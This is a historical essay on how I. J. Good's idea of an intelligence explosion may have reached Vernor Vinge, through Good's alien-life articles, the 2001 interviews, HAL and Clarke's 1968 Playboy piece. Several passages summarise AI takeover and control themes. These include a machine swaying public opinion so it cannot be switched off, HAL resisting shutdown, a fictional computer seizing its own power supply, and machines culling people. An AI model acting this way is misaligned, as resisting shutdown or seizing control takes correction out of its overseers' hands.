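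David Banks visited Good's office on December 23, 1993, nine months after Vinge's talk. Banks's introduction to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) describes Good's work on Bayesian statistics, contingency tables and the fast Fourier transform, and mentions chess, Go and grammar, but not the ultraintelligent machine. Barrat reports that Good explained in the interview that his interest in neural networks had moved him to write the 1965 paper.

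### Whether any of this reached Vinge

The *Omni* interview gave Vinge by far the best chance to encounter Good's idea well before he found the 1965 paper. Vinge published his own column on the Singularity in the same magazine exactly four years later, and writers often read the magazines they write for. If he did read the interview, his statement that he found the paper in the 1990s could still be true. But no testimony shows that he read it, and the known extract from his column lacks the central step of Good's argument.

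The interview also can't easily explain what Vinge printed in 1993. It could have been his only source only if it included both of the passages he quoted and the full reference. At most, he could have learned from it that the paper was worth looking for.

Vinge's essay contains two signs that he didn't know Good's 1970 paper. He complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", but in 1970 Good had considered whether people could switch an ultraintelligent machine off and had imagined it turning public opinion against its opponents. Vinge's own case against confinement also depends on a machine's ability to persuade people, and he was so careful about credit that he would probably have mentioned that Good had raised the idea first.

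The other sign is that Vinge did not quote Good's forecast naming 1993 or 1994. He was looking for precursors for his March 1993 talk, and he quoted Good's prediction of a machine "within the twentieth century." He would probably have quoted the more specific forecast if he had known about it, since he was speaking in one of the years it named.

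## Good's articles on extraterrestrial life and the Meta-Golden Rule

Good also discussed the intelligence explosion in a series of articles about life on other planets, which he revised and republished from 1964 to 1980. The articles reached people who were unlikely to read a survey volume on computing, such as subscribers to the BBC's weekly magazine. They are also a natural place to look for the Meta-Golden Rule, an idea of Good's that Vinge remembered from the 1960s.

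### Seven printings

The series began with a talk, "The Human Preserve", in May 1964. The Institute of Biology and the British Interplanetary Society, a group that promotes space travel, had invited Good to speak at a symposium on extraterrestrial life. His own list of publications connects the talk with these printings:

| Date | Title | Outlet | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | "The Human Preserve" | A journal of Britain's naval scientific service | 4 |
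| June 1965 | "Life Outside the Earth" | *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly | 3 |
| August 1965 | Japanese translation of the *Listener* article | A Japanese weekly newspaper | 2 |
| September 1965 | "The Human Preserve" | *Spaceflight*, the British Interplanetary Society's magazine | 5 |
| 1968 | "The Cosmic Club" | *Context*, the Virginia Tech publication | 9 |
| April 1969 | "The Chief Entities" | *Theoria to Theory*, a small British journal | 12 |
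| Spring 1980 | "The Chief Entities", shortened | *Cosmic Search*, an American magazine about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence | 5 |

Good changed the title three times, so a reader who knew one version could easily have missed the others.

Good's argument involved machines from early on. The physicist Hugh Everett, who like Good had worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, kept a copy of "The Human Preserve" among his papers. According to Everett's biographer, Good argued in it that self-copying intelligent machines would have taken over long ago if benevolent "Chief Entities" had not intervened. It isn't clear from that summary whether Good already described an intelligence explosion.

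The 1980 version does describe an ultraintelligent machine, and parts of its text seem much older than 1980. Good asks readers to suppose that people find robots living on the back of the moon, which is an odd example more than a decade after Apollo astronauts first flew around it. The passage on the machine may also go back to 1965, although he could have added it when he revised the article in 1969.

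### From the ultraintelligent machine to the galactic zoo

In *The Chief Entities*, Good (1980) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can do "every intellectual feat better than any man". This is slightly weaker than his 1965 definition, which required the machine to "far surpass" people. Once people have built one, he writes, they can leave the design of better and cheaper machines to "the machine and its progeny". He concludes, "Clearly, there will then be an intelligence explosion", and expects very rapid progress in medicine, space research and every other science.

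Good omits both the sentence about the last invention and the control proviso. In place of the proviso, he remarks more vaguely that a human committee might still offer "some ethical guidance", and that the machine might lack the right motivation unless its operator stayed in control. Unlike the proviso, the second remark treats control partly as a way to keep the machine working.

He also answers the objection that machines can't be creative. He thinks creativity consists of putting ideas together in unexpected ways, and a machine could try huge numbers of pairs of ideas. The remaining difficulty is testing which combinations are useful, and Good does not explain how to do that.

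Good then applies the argument to the rest of the galaxy. He accepts astronomers' view that it has at least a billion planetary systems, and biologists' view that life is very likely to develop where conditions are right. Life on earth has tended to become more complex, so he expects a reasonable share of the planets with large life forms to have produced advanced civilizations.

Nearly all of these civilizations should be far ahead of ours, because a million years is a very short time in the life of a galaxy. If civilizations had reached our level at a steady rate over five billion years, for example, only one in 5,000 would have done so within the last million years. Good argues that a civilization 100 million years ahead of us would have invented its ultraintelligent machine about 100 million years ago, unless a "galactic police force" had stopped it. Within a thousand years of that, its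 technology would be "unimaginable to us". This is close to Vinge's idea of the Technological Singularity, except that Good places the event in other civilizations' past as well as in our future.

Good doesn't expect every civilization to survive. Some destroy themselves, some use up their planets, and some become "redundant after inventing their ultraintelligent machines". He guesses that at least 10% achieve a planetary government and that at least 10% of those plan far enough ahead, which leaves at least 1%. Even if the galaxy had produced only 1,000 advanced civilizations, he thinks at least one would probably have survived. If each had an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one survivor would be

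1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

So "probably" looks like an understatement. But Good gives no evidence for either 10% figure, and the chances may not be independent. If ultraintelligent machines tend to make their builders redundant, that could have destroyed nearly all of the thousand.

In Good's account, the survivors live almost forever, have colonized the galaxy and have settled their conflicts. He prefers the name "Chief Entities" to "Top Beings" because the survivors might be machines or "biomachines", hybrids of machines and living things. He takes the fact that nobody from space has annihilated us as "strong evidence" that they keep the peace.

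This fact is less useful than Good thinks, judged by his own measure, the weight of evidence. We would expect to be here whether peaceful beings ran the galaxy or it was otherwise empty. Our survival is therefore evidence against hostile neighbors, but it doesn't favor peaceful neighbors over none at all. The physicist Freeman Dyson took the lack of visible neighbors more seriously. In an interview for an abandoned prologue to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Scraps from the Loft reproduces, he said he would expect a highly developed technological race to be as noticeable as life on Manhattan Island, and he found it "peculiar" that we see no trace of one.

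Good suggests that the silence is due to our living in a "galactic zoo". We may be good material for doctoral theses, and contact would bias the Chief Entities' statistics. He adds that it is better to live on a preserve than in a jungle, which explains the title of his 1964 talk. The astronomer John Ball published a similar explanation in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). In Good's version, the silence will end soon after people build an ultraintelligent machine, because the Chief Entities will have to reveal themselves before we become "obstreperous". He also suggests that they may be waiting for our machines to take over, "especially if they themselves are machines!"

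Readers of *Cosmic Search* could therefore learn Good's definition and the phrase "intelligence explosion" without knowing about the 1965 paper. The author note at the end lists two of his books on probability and his 1962 anthology, but not the paper. Vinge could not have taken his 1993 quotation from this text, which has a different definition and lacks both the "last invention" sentence and the proviso about keeping the machine under control.

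### The rule in Vinge's essay

In the 1993 essay, Vinge introduces Good's Meta-Golden Rule while considering how superhuman minds might treat lesser ones. He imagines minds of roughly human intelligence working as components of larger systems, some of them only processing signals. He paraphrases Good's rule as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

He finds the idea "wonderful" and "paradoxical", and reports that most of his friends don't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The ordinary Golden Rule has a fairly clear payoff between equals who meet repeatedly, since each can return a kindness or punish a cruelty. An inferior may be unable to do either. Anyone who follows the Meta-Golden Rule hopes to be treated well by a superior who has received nothing in return.

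A simple model shows the difficulty. Let *c* be the cost of treating inferiors well, and *b* the value of good treatment by a superior. Let *p* be the chance of receiving that treatment if you follow the rule, and *q* the chance if you don't. On average, following the rule pays only if

*b*(*p* − *q*) > *c*.

If the superior neither knows nor cares how you treat your inferiors, *p* equals *q*, and you lose *c* by following the rule and gain nothing. If the superior is watching, as Good's Chief Entities are, *p* could be higher than *q*.

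Vinge also writes that if people managed to follow the rule, that "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". Human kindness to weaker creatures would then be evidence that powerful minds can be kind to weaker ones, even if it did not cause those powerful minds to be kind. Near the end of the essay, he cites the rule again as one of the "glimmerings" of an ethics for a world in which people can copy and merge parts of their minds.

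### Looking for the source

Vinge could not find the source of the rule. In note 11 of his list of sources, which begins "Help!", he says he has "the clear recollection of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s". The entry directly above is his full reference to Good's 1965 paper, so he evidently did not think the rule came from that paper.

The 1980 text of "The Chief Entities" contains most of the ideas needed to arrive at the Meta-Golden Rule, but not the rule itself. In his example of robots on the moon, Good expects that people who felt threatened would be tempted to destroy most of the robots and keep a few in captivity for research. He adds that people would do so with a better conscience if they believed the robots were not conscious. Later in the article, humans are the research specimens and the Chief Entities are the scientists. The Meta-Golden Rule would link the two cases, because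 under it people should treat the robots as they hope the Chief Entities will treat humans.

Good also recognizes the problem of incentives. He writes that "fear of retaliation" will probably influence our galactic politics more than ethics will, until we reach "cosmic maturity". Fear of retaliation gives people a reason to treat equals and superiors well, but it doesn't protect robots that can't fight back.

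The 1980 article is a shortened version, so Good may have cut the rule from it. The best places to look for the rule are the longer printings of 1968 and 1969, followed by those of 1964 and 1965. All of these printings are early enough to fit Vinge's recollection.

Good's 1962 anthology is another possibility, since a one-sentence rule would fit in a book of half-developed ideas. "Ethical machines" has a relevant title but appeared in 1982, too late to be the source of anything Vinge heard in the 1960s. Good's interview for the prologue to *2001* fits in date and subject, but Stanley Kubrick cut the prologue, and the interview is not among the eleven that Scraps from the Loft reprints from a 1970 book about the film.

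Clarke's January 1968 *Playboy* article, *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, discusses how people and aliens might behave toward each other. Neither Good's name nor the rule seems to appear in it, though the scanned text is garbled in places. In a related passage near the end, Clarke says people would have a better chance of living with aliens if they first learned to live with one another and with the other intelligent creatures on earth, and he condemns the slaughter of blue whales. He also suggests that gentleness and tolerance may have great survival value once people go out into space.

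This is similar to the Meta-Golden Rule. In December 1968, Clarke also quoted Good on machine intelligence in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy. Someone who read both articles could have misattributed Clarke's idea to Good 25 years later. There is no evidence that Vinge did so, and such a mistake would not explain the rule's unusual name.

No statement of the rule by Good has turned up. Its name sounds like him, since he enjoyed coining terms such as "megakeynes" and "Ludditeniks", and he called life's tendency toward complexity the "Fourth Law of Thermodynamics". This similarity is weak evidence for Vinge's attribution.

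### Metalaw and Seneca

When Vinge asked for help online, people pointed him to writings on metalaw by Andrew Haley, an American space lawyer, and G. Harry Stine, an engineer and science-fiction writer. Haley introduced the idea in 1956 at an astronautical congress in Rome. Freitas (1979) explains in *Xenology* that Haley wanted a law for "intelligent beings of different natures" and thought the Golden Rule a poor basis for it. Treating aliens as humans would like to be treated might destroy them. For example, a host who gave an alien visitor plenty of oxygen could be poisoning it.

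Haley therefore proposed treating others as they wish to be treated, and called this the Great Rule of Metalaw. Time reported his talk that year, so the idea reached ordinary American readers well before the 1960s.

Haley's rule replaces one's own preferences in the Golden Rule with the alien's. The Meta-Golden Rule keeps one's own preferences as the standard but adds a third party, the superior whose kindness one would want. Haley's objection applies to it as much as to the Golden Rule, because what a person would want from a superior may be bad for an inferior of another species. Someone who had accepted Haley's argument would be unlikely to propose the rule in Vinge's form.

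The critic S. W. Greenwood, whom Freitas quotes, objected to Haley's rule by asking what an astronaut should do if an alien wanted his vehicle, equipment and crew. The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan later worked out a more careful system, which Freitas (1977) sets out as eleven rules in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*. One rule excuses a race from any duty that would amount to suicide, and the last makes helping another race an ethical principle but not a legal one. Fasan's system forbids races from harming each other, but it does not seem to legally require the generosity that the stronger party should show under the Meta-Golden Rule.

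Stine's article "How to Get along with Extraterrestrials ... or Your Neighbor", which Vinge cites, appeared in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in February 1980. It can't be what Vinge heard in the 1960s, and he presents it only as a related item.

The Roman philosopher Seneca came much closer to Vinge's paraphrase nearly two thousand years ago. In a letter about the treatment of slaves, he wrote "Treat your inferior as you would wish your superior to treat you", in the translation given by Akarinohon's *Silver Rule*. The wording is almost the same, and so is the setting, since Vinge was worried about minds that exist to serve more powerful ones. If Good did propose the rule, he probably contributed the name and perhaps its application to machines or aliens, rather than the principle itself. Vinge doesn't mention Seneca, and it seems the people who tried to help him didn't either.

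### How far to trust the recollection

Vinge's note is the best evidence that he had come across any of Good's ideas before the 1990s. In it he names Good and gives a decade, and he had no obvious reason to invent the claim. If anything, it was slightly embarrassing, since he had to admit that he could not support the attribution. He may have cut the rule from the magazine version because he never found the source, or to save space.

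But he was recalling something from at least 23 years earlier, and a clear memory can still be wrong. He could have heard of the rule in the 1980s, when "Ethical machines" was available, and misremembered the decade. He could also have combined separate ideas. The Golden Rule was already a theme in science fiction about aliens. In *Do Unto Others* (Clifton, 1958), a story in the magazine *If*, natives of another planet take the rule to heart, and Vinge's list of sources includes two stories from *If*. Someone who had come across both "metalaw" and the Golden Rule might later remember a "Meta-Golden Rule". That would explain the name, but not the rule's mention of inferiors and superiors or the credit to Good.

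If the recollection is right, Vinge knew of one of Good's ideas by 1969, but that doesn't mean he knew of the 1965 paper. The note is consistent with his later statement that he didn't find the paper until about the 1990s.

He may also have known about the intelligence explosion, depending on how he learned of the rule. If he read about the rule in one of the articles on extraterrestrial life, he may well have read about ultraintelligent machines there too. If he read about it in the 1962 anthology, that book also contained Good's early account of machines designing better machines. Either way, he could have absorbed the argument decades before he found the paper and forgotten where it came from.

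Several steps in that chain are uncertain. Someone who is 80% confident in the recollection, and sees a 50% chance that the rule came from one of these publications and a 50% chance that Vinge read the relevant pages himself, should give the whole chain a 20% chance. These numbers are guesses, and Vinge's memory of "hearing about" the rule is a reason to lower the last one. A friend could easily have repeated those eleven words to him without mentioning an ultraintelligent machine.

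## Good's part in the making of 2001: A Space Odyssey

In 1966 Good gave a filmed interview for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Stanley Kubrick was making with Arthur C. Clarke, but Kubrick cut the interview. There is little evidence that Good did anything else for the film, though biographers have since called him an adviser or consultant on it, and an archivist has credited him with some influence on HAL 9000, its murderous computer. If he did help to shape HAL, the film could have brought his ideas to a huge audience, including most science-fiction writers.

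### An interview for the prologue

Kubrick planned to open the film with ten minutes of scientists and thinkers discussing extraterrestrial life. His assistant Anthony Frewin told Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, that Kubrick was worried people would otherwise see "a bug-eyed monster film". According to Film Stories' *Stanley Kubrick*, 21 eminent people received a letter in 1966 inviting them to discuss on camera whether humans are alone in the universe. Kubrick wrote the letter, and another assistant, Roger Caras, sent it. Frederick Ordway, the production's scientific expert, helped choose the recipients. Hunt (2006) describes in *Are We Alone?* how Caras then traveled the world with a 35-millimeter camera to record their answers.

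Barnes names Good among the interviewees, along with the writer Isaac Asimov, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the astronomer Bernard Lovell. Poole (2018), in *The Myth of Progress*, writes of "dozens" of interviews, but Frewin, who later edited the transcripts, put the number at 21.

The letter concerned extraterrestrial life, and Good had spoken on that subject in May 1964 at the invitation of the British Interplanetary Society. Clarke had belonged to the society since at least the 1940s, so he could easily have known of Good as someone with ideas about aliens. The Guardian reasoned in its obituary that Good, having written the 1965 paper, "must have seemed the obvious man" to consult about a film with a supercomputer in it, but this is a guess about Kubrick's motives.

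### Evidence of further advice

The best evidence that Good did more is a photograph of him with Ordway at the film's studio in Borehamwood, just north of London. Virginia Tech's archive record, *Fred Ordway III and I. J. Good*, describes Good as Kubrick's "scientific advisor". A post by a Virginia Tech archivist, *I. J. (Jack) Good*, dates the picture to 1966 and adds that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good", but cites no letter, script note or recollection to support this.

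The photograph shows that Good visited the studio in Borehamwood and met Ordway. But he may have gone there just to give his interview. Ordway had helped to choose the interviewees, and Good was then working in and around Oxford, an easy trip away. The photograph fits a visit for the interview about as well as it fits a role as adviser.

Virginia Tech's 2009 notice of Good's death says instead that he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific issues. This looks like a garbled version of the English visit. In *What was HAL?*, a study based on Kubrick's papers, Abrams (2017) writes that the main shooting ran from December 1965 to July 1966. Work on the special effects went on for almost two more years, so Good could have advised on those, but nothing else suggests that he did. A biographical entry hosted by the University of St Andrews states only that he "advised Stanley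 Kubrick in connection with" the film, which could describe the interview.

Other people's advice is better documented. On September 22, 1965, Kubrick sent Caras a memo, reproduced in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, asking for someone to help with dialogue and jargon in the computer scenes. He wanted a person who was thinking about the future of computers and asked whether IBM could assign someone from England. Kubrick was asking IBM to provide the expert, and no reply naming Good has come to light, although Good would have suited him well because he worked at a computing laboratory in England and had once consulted for IBM.

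Abrams quotes other letters about IBM's help, including one about a computer design that Kubrick found too complex. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky recorded his own account of working with Kubrick, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, in which he recalls doubting that talking computers would understand much of what they were saying. No comparable account by Good has turned up.

If one exists, it is probably among Good's own papers. The record of the photograph refers to pages 1906 to 1916 of his bound collected works. According to Virginia Tech's *Irving J. Good Papers*, these volumes include interviews and correspondence and are open to researchers. The eleven pages might contain letters from Kubrick or only a copy of the interview.

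### What Good said about machines

Barnes gives the fullest account of what Good told the interviewer. Good suggested that telepathy could be the next stage in human evolution and that computers might have personality traits. Almost forty years later, he stood by his comments and gave his Windows 98 computer as an example. He said it told lies and behaved in ways that people would call neurotic in a human.

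Barnes also reports that some of the interviewees talked about "ultra-intelligent" computers. He doesn't attribute the word to anyone, but it was Good's term, so Good probably used it. Barnes doesn't report Good arguing that such a machine would design a better one, but he was choosing striking predictions for a newspaper article and could easily have left that out. The full transcript, which Frewin published, would show whether Good made the argument.

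Some evidence suggests the argument came up during the interviews. The physicist Gerald Feinberg told the interviewer he hoped the superintelligent machine "isn't literally mankind's last invention". The word "literally" suggests he was responding to a phrase someone had just used, and "mankind's last invention" is very close to Good's wording. The interviewer could have found the phrase in the 1965 paper or heard it from Good, or Feinberg could have read the paper himself.

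Feinberg didn't expect machines to decide that people were unnecessary, because machines have no motives except those that people give them. He thought that if machines started to improve themselves, the results would be as much our inventions as theirs. Good had also said in his 1959 report that people would have to supply the machines' aims, but he treated this as an important task, whereas Feinberg found it reassuring. Sharing the credit for a machine's inventions also wouldn't keep people in control of them.

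The interviews also make it less likely that HAL's personality came from Good. Feinberg talked about treating mental illness in machines, and Frederick Durant, a space expert at the Smithsonian Institution, discussed whether machines could feel pain or become neurotic. Two people are unlikely to have raised such ideas unprompted in interviews about alien life, so the interviewer was probably asking about themes already in the script. Good's remark about personality traits may have answered the same question.

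According to Abrams, Kubrick and Clarke finished their first full screenplay in July 1965, and HAL is already a conscious being "capable of pain and pleasure" in a draft from February 1966. Good could have suggested HAL's consciousness only if he spoke to Kubrick by very early 1966.

### How the transcripts came out

The public never saw the prologue. Kubrick dropped it immediately after the first screening for MGM studio executives in Culver City, California, according to a 1970 book that Scraps from the Loft excerpts. Frewin said Kubrick cut it because the film kept getting longer. Even if Kubrick had kept it, ten minutes shared equally among 21 people would have given each of them less than half a minute. Good would have had to speak quickly to fit in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the argument that follows, which together come to about 90 words.

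The footage has disappeared. Frewin searched for it to include on a DVD, and he thinks it may be mislabeled in a film laboratory. During the search he found transcripts that Kubrick's secretary had prepared for the editing. He published the complete interviews in his book *Are We Alone?* in 2005, twelve years after Vinge's essay.

Some of the interviews had appeared much earlier in Jerome Agel's paperback *The Making of Kubrick's 2001* (1970). Its section on the prologue, on pages 27 to 57, printed edited transcripts of eleven of them but left out Good's, Asimov's and Mead's. FilmBook describes the paperback as 368 pages long and says it includes interviews with technical advisers, so Good could appear elsewhere in it.

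Agel's book did include Feinberg's remarks about the last invention and self-improving machines, but without Good's name. It also reprinted Kubrick's 1968 Playboy interview, in which Kubrick suggests that older forms of life may have turned from biological species into "immortal machine entities" and later into beings of pure energy, with an intelligence "ungraspable by humans". This is close to Vinge's claim that people can't foresee what greater intelligences will do, but Kubrick is describing a very long evolution, not a sudden explosion like Good's.

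### "Minsky and Good"

Good's name reached the public in Clarke's novel, published in July 1968. In a passage quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, Clarke writes that Minsky and Good had shown in the 1980s how neural networks "could be generated automatically" to suit any learning program. People could then build a computer like HAL by growing an artificial brain, in a process much like the development of a human one.

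Clarke's passage suits Good's interests, since Good had written about Rosenblatt's Perceptron and about how groups of neurons might store memories. But it leaves out the step that would cause an intelligence explosion, in which machines take over the design work. In the passage, people have discovered how to grow brains, and Clarke doesn't suggest that those brains will improve the method. He does describe the networks as "self replicated", but a machine that only copies itself produces one that is no better at design.

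The IEEE Computer Society adds "Marvin" and "Jack" in square brackets, so Clarke seems to have printed only the two surnames. A reader who had never heard of Good would have found it hard to look him up, and could even have taken him for an invented character, since the discovery is set in the 1980s.

Good later wished that Clarke had written "1990s". That would have fitted his own 1970 forecast for the ultraintelligent machine.

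### HAL and the ultraintelligent machine

*The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (Computer History Museum, 2001) lists HAL's abilities as speaking, reasoning, seeing, playing chess, planning and expressing emotions. HAL runs the spaceship and beats the astronaut Frank Poole at chess, but it falls well short of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The other astronaut, David Bowman, gets back into the ship after HAL shuts him out, and then disconnects HAL. HAL also never tries to design a better computer.

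The film also differs from Good's paper in why the machine is dangerous. Kubrick described HAL to Caras as "a psychotic computer", and the astronauts are in danger because it breaks down. An ultraintelligent machine could make people redundant while working as its builders intended. Making it more reliable would not stop it from designing a better machine, though someone who knew only HAL might conclude that more reliable computers would solve the problem.

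HAL isn't "docile", so in that respect it fails Good's control proviso. Bowman still regains control without its help. As he shuts it down piece by piece, HAL admits to some poor decisions and tells him it is feeling much better, but he doesn't change his mind. The propagandist machine that Good imagined in 1970 and the confined machine in Vinge's argument against confinement would both be much harder to resist.

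### Whether it could have reached Vinge

Vinge could easily have come across both the film and the novel. Poole notes that the film drew record audiences and was still running in many cities more than a year after its release, when Apollo 11 landed on the moon. It would be surprising if a science-fiction writer of Vinge's generation had missed it. But almost all such writers would have seen it whether or not they had heard of Good's argument, so we can infer very little from this about how Vinge learned of the argument.

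The material connected with 2001 doesn't match Vinge's essay well. HAL doesn't illustrate an intelligence explosion, and Clarke's passage on Minsky and Good lacks both Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his proviso about keeping it under control. None of Agel's eleven transcripts could have supplied the sentences Vinge quoted in 1993.

Feinberg's interview does overlap with the essay in two other places. He looked forward to a partnership in which people and machines would each do the kinds of thinking they do best, which resembles Vinge's "Intelligence Amplification". He also pointed out that signals travel at a few hundred feet a second in nerves but at close to the speed of light in electronic machines. If we take 300 feet a second for nerves, the ratio is

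984,000,000 / 300 ≈ 3.3 million.

This is the same order of magnitude as the millionfold speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner. But anyone who knew the two speeds could have done the division, and many people had written about partnerships between humans and computers by 1993. Neither overlap is good evidence that Vinge had read Agel's book.

No known statement by Vinge connects Good with the film. He remembered hearing of the Meta-Golden Rule in the 1960s, which fits the date of Good's interview, but he couldn't have read the interview before 2005.

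At most, the novel could have made Good's name familiar enough for Vinge to notice it elsewhere. He might have noticed it in the January 1979 *Omni* interview, which, according to the archivist's post, eventually turned to the consequences of ultraintelligent machines. Clarke had already quoted Good on machine intelligence in *Playboy* in December 1968, five months after the novel came out.

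## Arthur C. Clarke's account of Good's argument in Playboy

Arthur C. Clarke probably gave Good's argument its largest audience before 1993. Playboy, which sold several million copies a month in the late 1960s, published his article "The Mind of the Machine" in December 1968. Even if only one buyer in a hundred read the article, tens of thousands of people came across Good's name and his idea of an ultraintelligent machine. But Clarke didn't give the title of the 1965 paper, and he changed its argument.

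### A chain reaction among machines

Clarke first asks whether a machine can think. He explains Turing's test, in which a person converses by teleprinter with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a machine. He also quotes a confident passage from *Intelligence in the Universe*, which Ordway, the scientific expert on *2001*, co-wrote. He concedes that only a "rabid fringe", as the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge called it, thought computers were already thinking, but he expects the fringe to be right in the long run.

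He then quotes Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky also wondered whether people could keep some control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke calls that phrase "ominous" and complains that hardly any studies of computers and society had dealt with the problem.

Clarke's version of the intelligence explosion comes next, in his own words and before he mentions Good. Once machines become intelligent, he writes, they will quickly improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". Only then does he introduce "Dr. Irving John Good, of Trinity College, Oxford" as a scientist who has thought hard about the matter. The passage on Good takes up fewer than 200 words of a long article, and it differs from the 1965 paper in almost every detail:

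| | Good, 1965 | Clarke in Playboy, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human | None |
| What starts the runaway | An ultraintelligent machine designs a better one | Merely intelligent machines improve themselves |
| Name for it | "Intelligence explosion" | "Chain reaction" and "mental explosion" |
| Speed | No figure | A "very few" computer generations of perhaps a few months each |
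| Survival | "Depends on" building the machine early | "May depend" on building such machines |
| "Last invention" | "Need ever make", with the control proviso | "Need make", without the proviso |
| Danger to people | They might become "redundant" | They may become the "other animals" |

Clarke reverses the order of events. In Good's argument, people build an ultraintelligent machine, which then sets off the explosion. In Clarke's, people build a merely intelligent machine, and the chain reaction produces the ultraintelligent one. Clarke's version therefore relies more on the early machines, which may be no better at design than their builders, while Good's first machine is already far better. Clarke also omits Good's reason for expecting progress, which is that designing machines is an intellectual activity.

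One advantage of Clarke's order is that people don't have to build an ultraintelligent machine themselves. Good had to assume that they could build one for about twice the cost of a machine with ordinary human intelligence. Clarke also specifies a speed. If "very few" means four generations and each lasts four months, the process takes 16 months. He gives no evidence for this speed, but it conveys better than anything in Good's famous paragraph how sudden the change might be.

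### What Clarke did with the quotations

Clarke quotes Good's sentence about the last invention but ends it before "provided that", where Good adds a condition about whether people can control the machine. Clarke then picks out "need" as "the operative word". He explains that nearly everyone who ever lived has had to act out of necessity, and that ultraintelligent machines will force people to think about what human life is for. Someone who knew only Clarke's version could have taken the sentence for a remark about leisure.

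Clarke raises the question of control through Minsky, and again near the end through a short story by Fredric Brown, in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that people no longer control its power supply, then answers, "Now there is." But Clarke doesn't say that Good had made control a condition of his own argument.

Clarke also gives a reason for Good's view about survival, though Good's opening sentence gives none. Machines more intelligent than people, Clarke writes, "can answer all our questions and solve all our problems". Good expected the machines to create social problems and thought only that they "might" be able to solve them, along with those caused by "microbes and men". Clarke at least kept a softened form of the claim about survival. Barrat observes that people who quote Good usually leave that claim out.

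Clarke's version of the "last invention" line omits the word "ever". Good wrote "need ever make" in his famous paragraph and "need make" in his conclusions. Clarke's sentence begins like the one in the famous paragraph and ends like the one in the conclusions, so he may have combined them, copied carelessly or used another text in which Good repeated the line. A later quotation with the same mixture may well have come from Clarke.

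### The remark about fire

Clarke also quotes Good as writing, "If we build an ultraintelligent machine, we will be playing with fire," but adding that people had played with fire before and that it had "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replies that when the machine arrives "we may be the 'other animals'", and tells readers to look at what has happened to those animals.

The reply identifies the weak point in Good's comparison. Fire kept animals away because only people could use it. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at working out how to use things, including other machines, so unlike fire, it might not remain an advantage to people.

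Clarke assumes that the more intelligent species ends up in charge. Good noted in the 1965 paper that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are, their intelligence hasn't protected them from whalers, which would count against Clarke's assumption. Intelligence gives control only when it comes with some means of acting on the world, which a machine would have if people put it to work.

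The source of the fire remark is still unknown. It doesn't appear in the 1965 paper's introduction, its section on the machine's value or its conclusions, and it would be out of place in the technical sections between them. It also isn't in Good's 1962 chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence, which doesn't use the word "ultraintelligent".

Clarke mentions one paper by title, "Can an Android Feel Pain?" Good lists it as forthcoming in a note to the 1962 chapter, as "The mind-body problem, or could an android feel pain?" It is an unlikely source for the remark, because Good had written it by 1962 and his earliest known dated use of "ultraintelligent" is in his draft of April 1963.

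Good's *New Scientist* article of April 1965 is a better candidate, since the quip suits a short piece for general readers. "The Human Preserve", which *Spaceflight* printed in September 1965, is also a better candidate. Clarke belonged to the society that published the magazine, and Good discussed the possibility that people live like animals on someone else's reserve, so a joke about "the other animals" would fit well there.

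Good could also have made the remark in his 1966 interview for *2001*, since Clarke was writing the film with Kubrick and could have seen a transcript. Frewin's 2005 book would show whether the remark is in the interview. Clarke introduces it with "Dr. Good has written", which suggests an article or a private letter slightly more than an interview. If it was a letter, Clarke's article may be the only place the remark was printed, and anyone who quoted it later would then have depended on him.

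### Other uses and reprints

Clarke also used Good's term in a 1968 interview with Pacifica Radio, a network of listener-supported American stations. He suggested that living things are an intermediate stage in evolution, that "the ultraintelligent machines" may supersede people, and that pure energy or spirit may in turn supersede the machines. *Arthur C. Clarke* (Benningfield, 2017) includes a clip of the interview. Kubrick described nearly the same sequence in his Playboy interview that year.

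Clarke doesn't name Good in the clip or explain how one machine would lead to a better one. Listeners could have picked up the word "ultraintelligent" and thought Clarke had coined it. The clip brought the term to new people but, unlike a citation, didn't connect it to the 1965 paper.

After 1968, the article's reach depended more on reprints than on the magazine, because libraries were more likely to keep a book by a famous author. Clarke's collection *Report on Planet Three* came out in 1972, early enough to have influenced Vinge, but whether it includes "The Mind of the Machine" is unconfirmed. The article does appear in Clarke's essay collection *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, but that book came out in 1999, six years after Vinge's essay.

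The 1999 text differs from the magazine's in at least one passage, where Playboy printed "If the machines decide" and the book has "If the ultraintelligent machines decide". The quotations from Good could differ too, so anyone using the missing "ever" to trace a later quotation would need to check both versions.

### Two later readers

More than thirty years later, Fehlinger (2001) recalled the article in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, a message to the Extropians list, an online discussion group for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. He remembered that Clarke had written a magazine article on artificial intelligence in 1968 or 1969, and was "pretty sure" he had read it in his cousin's copy of Playboy. He was right about the author, subject, magazine and approximate date.

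Fehlinger had remembered Clarke's grim joke about population. Clarke thought that an automated world might need only a million people. If the machines regarded a larger population as an epidemic, he wrote, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped that this "will not be necessary". That cutoff would leave roughly the number Clarke had in mind. On the usual IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores above 150, or about 1.3 million of the three billion people Clarke was counting. Fehlinger thought he remembered the joke because he wondered whether he would be spared himself.

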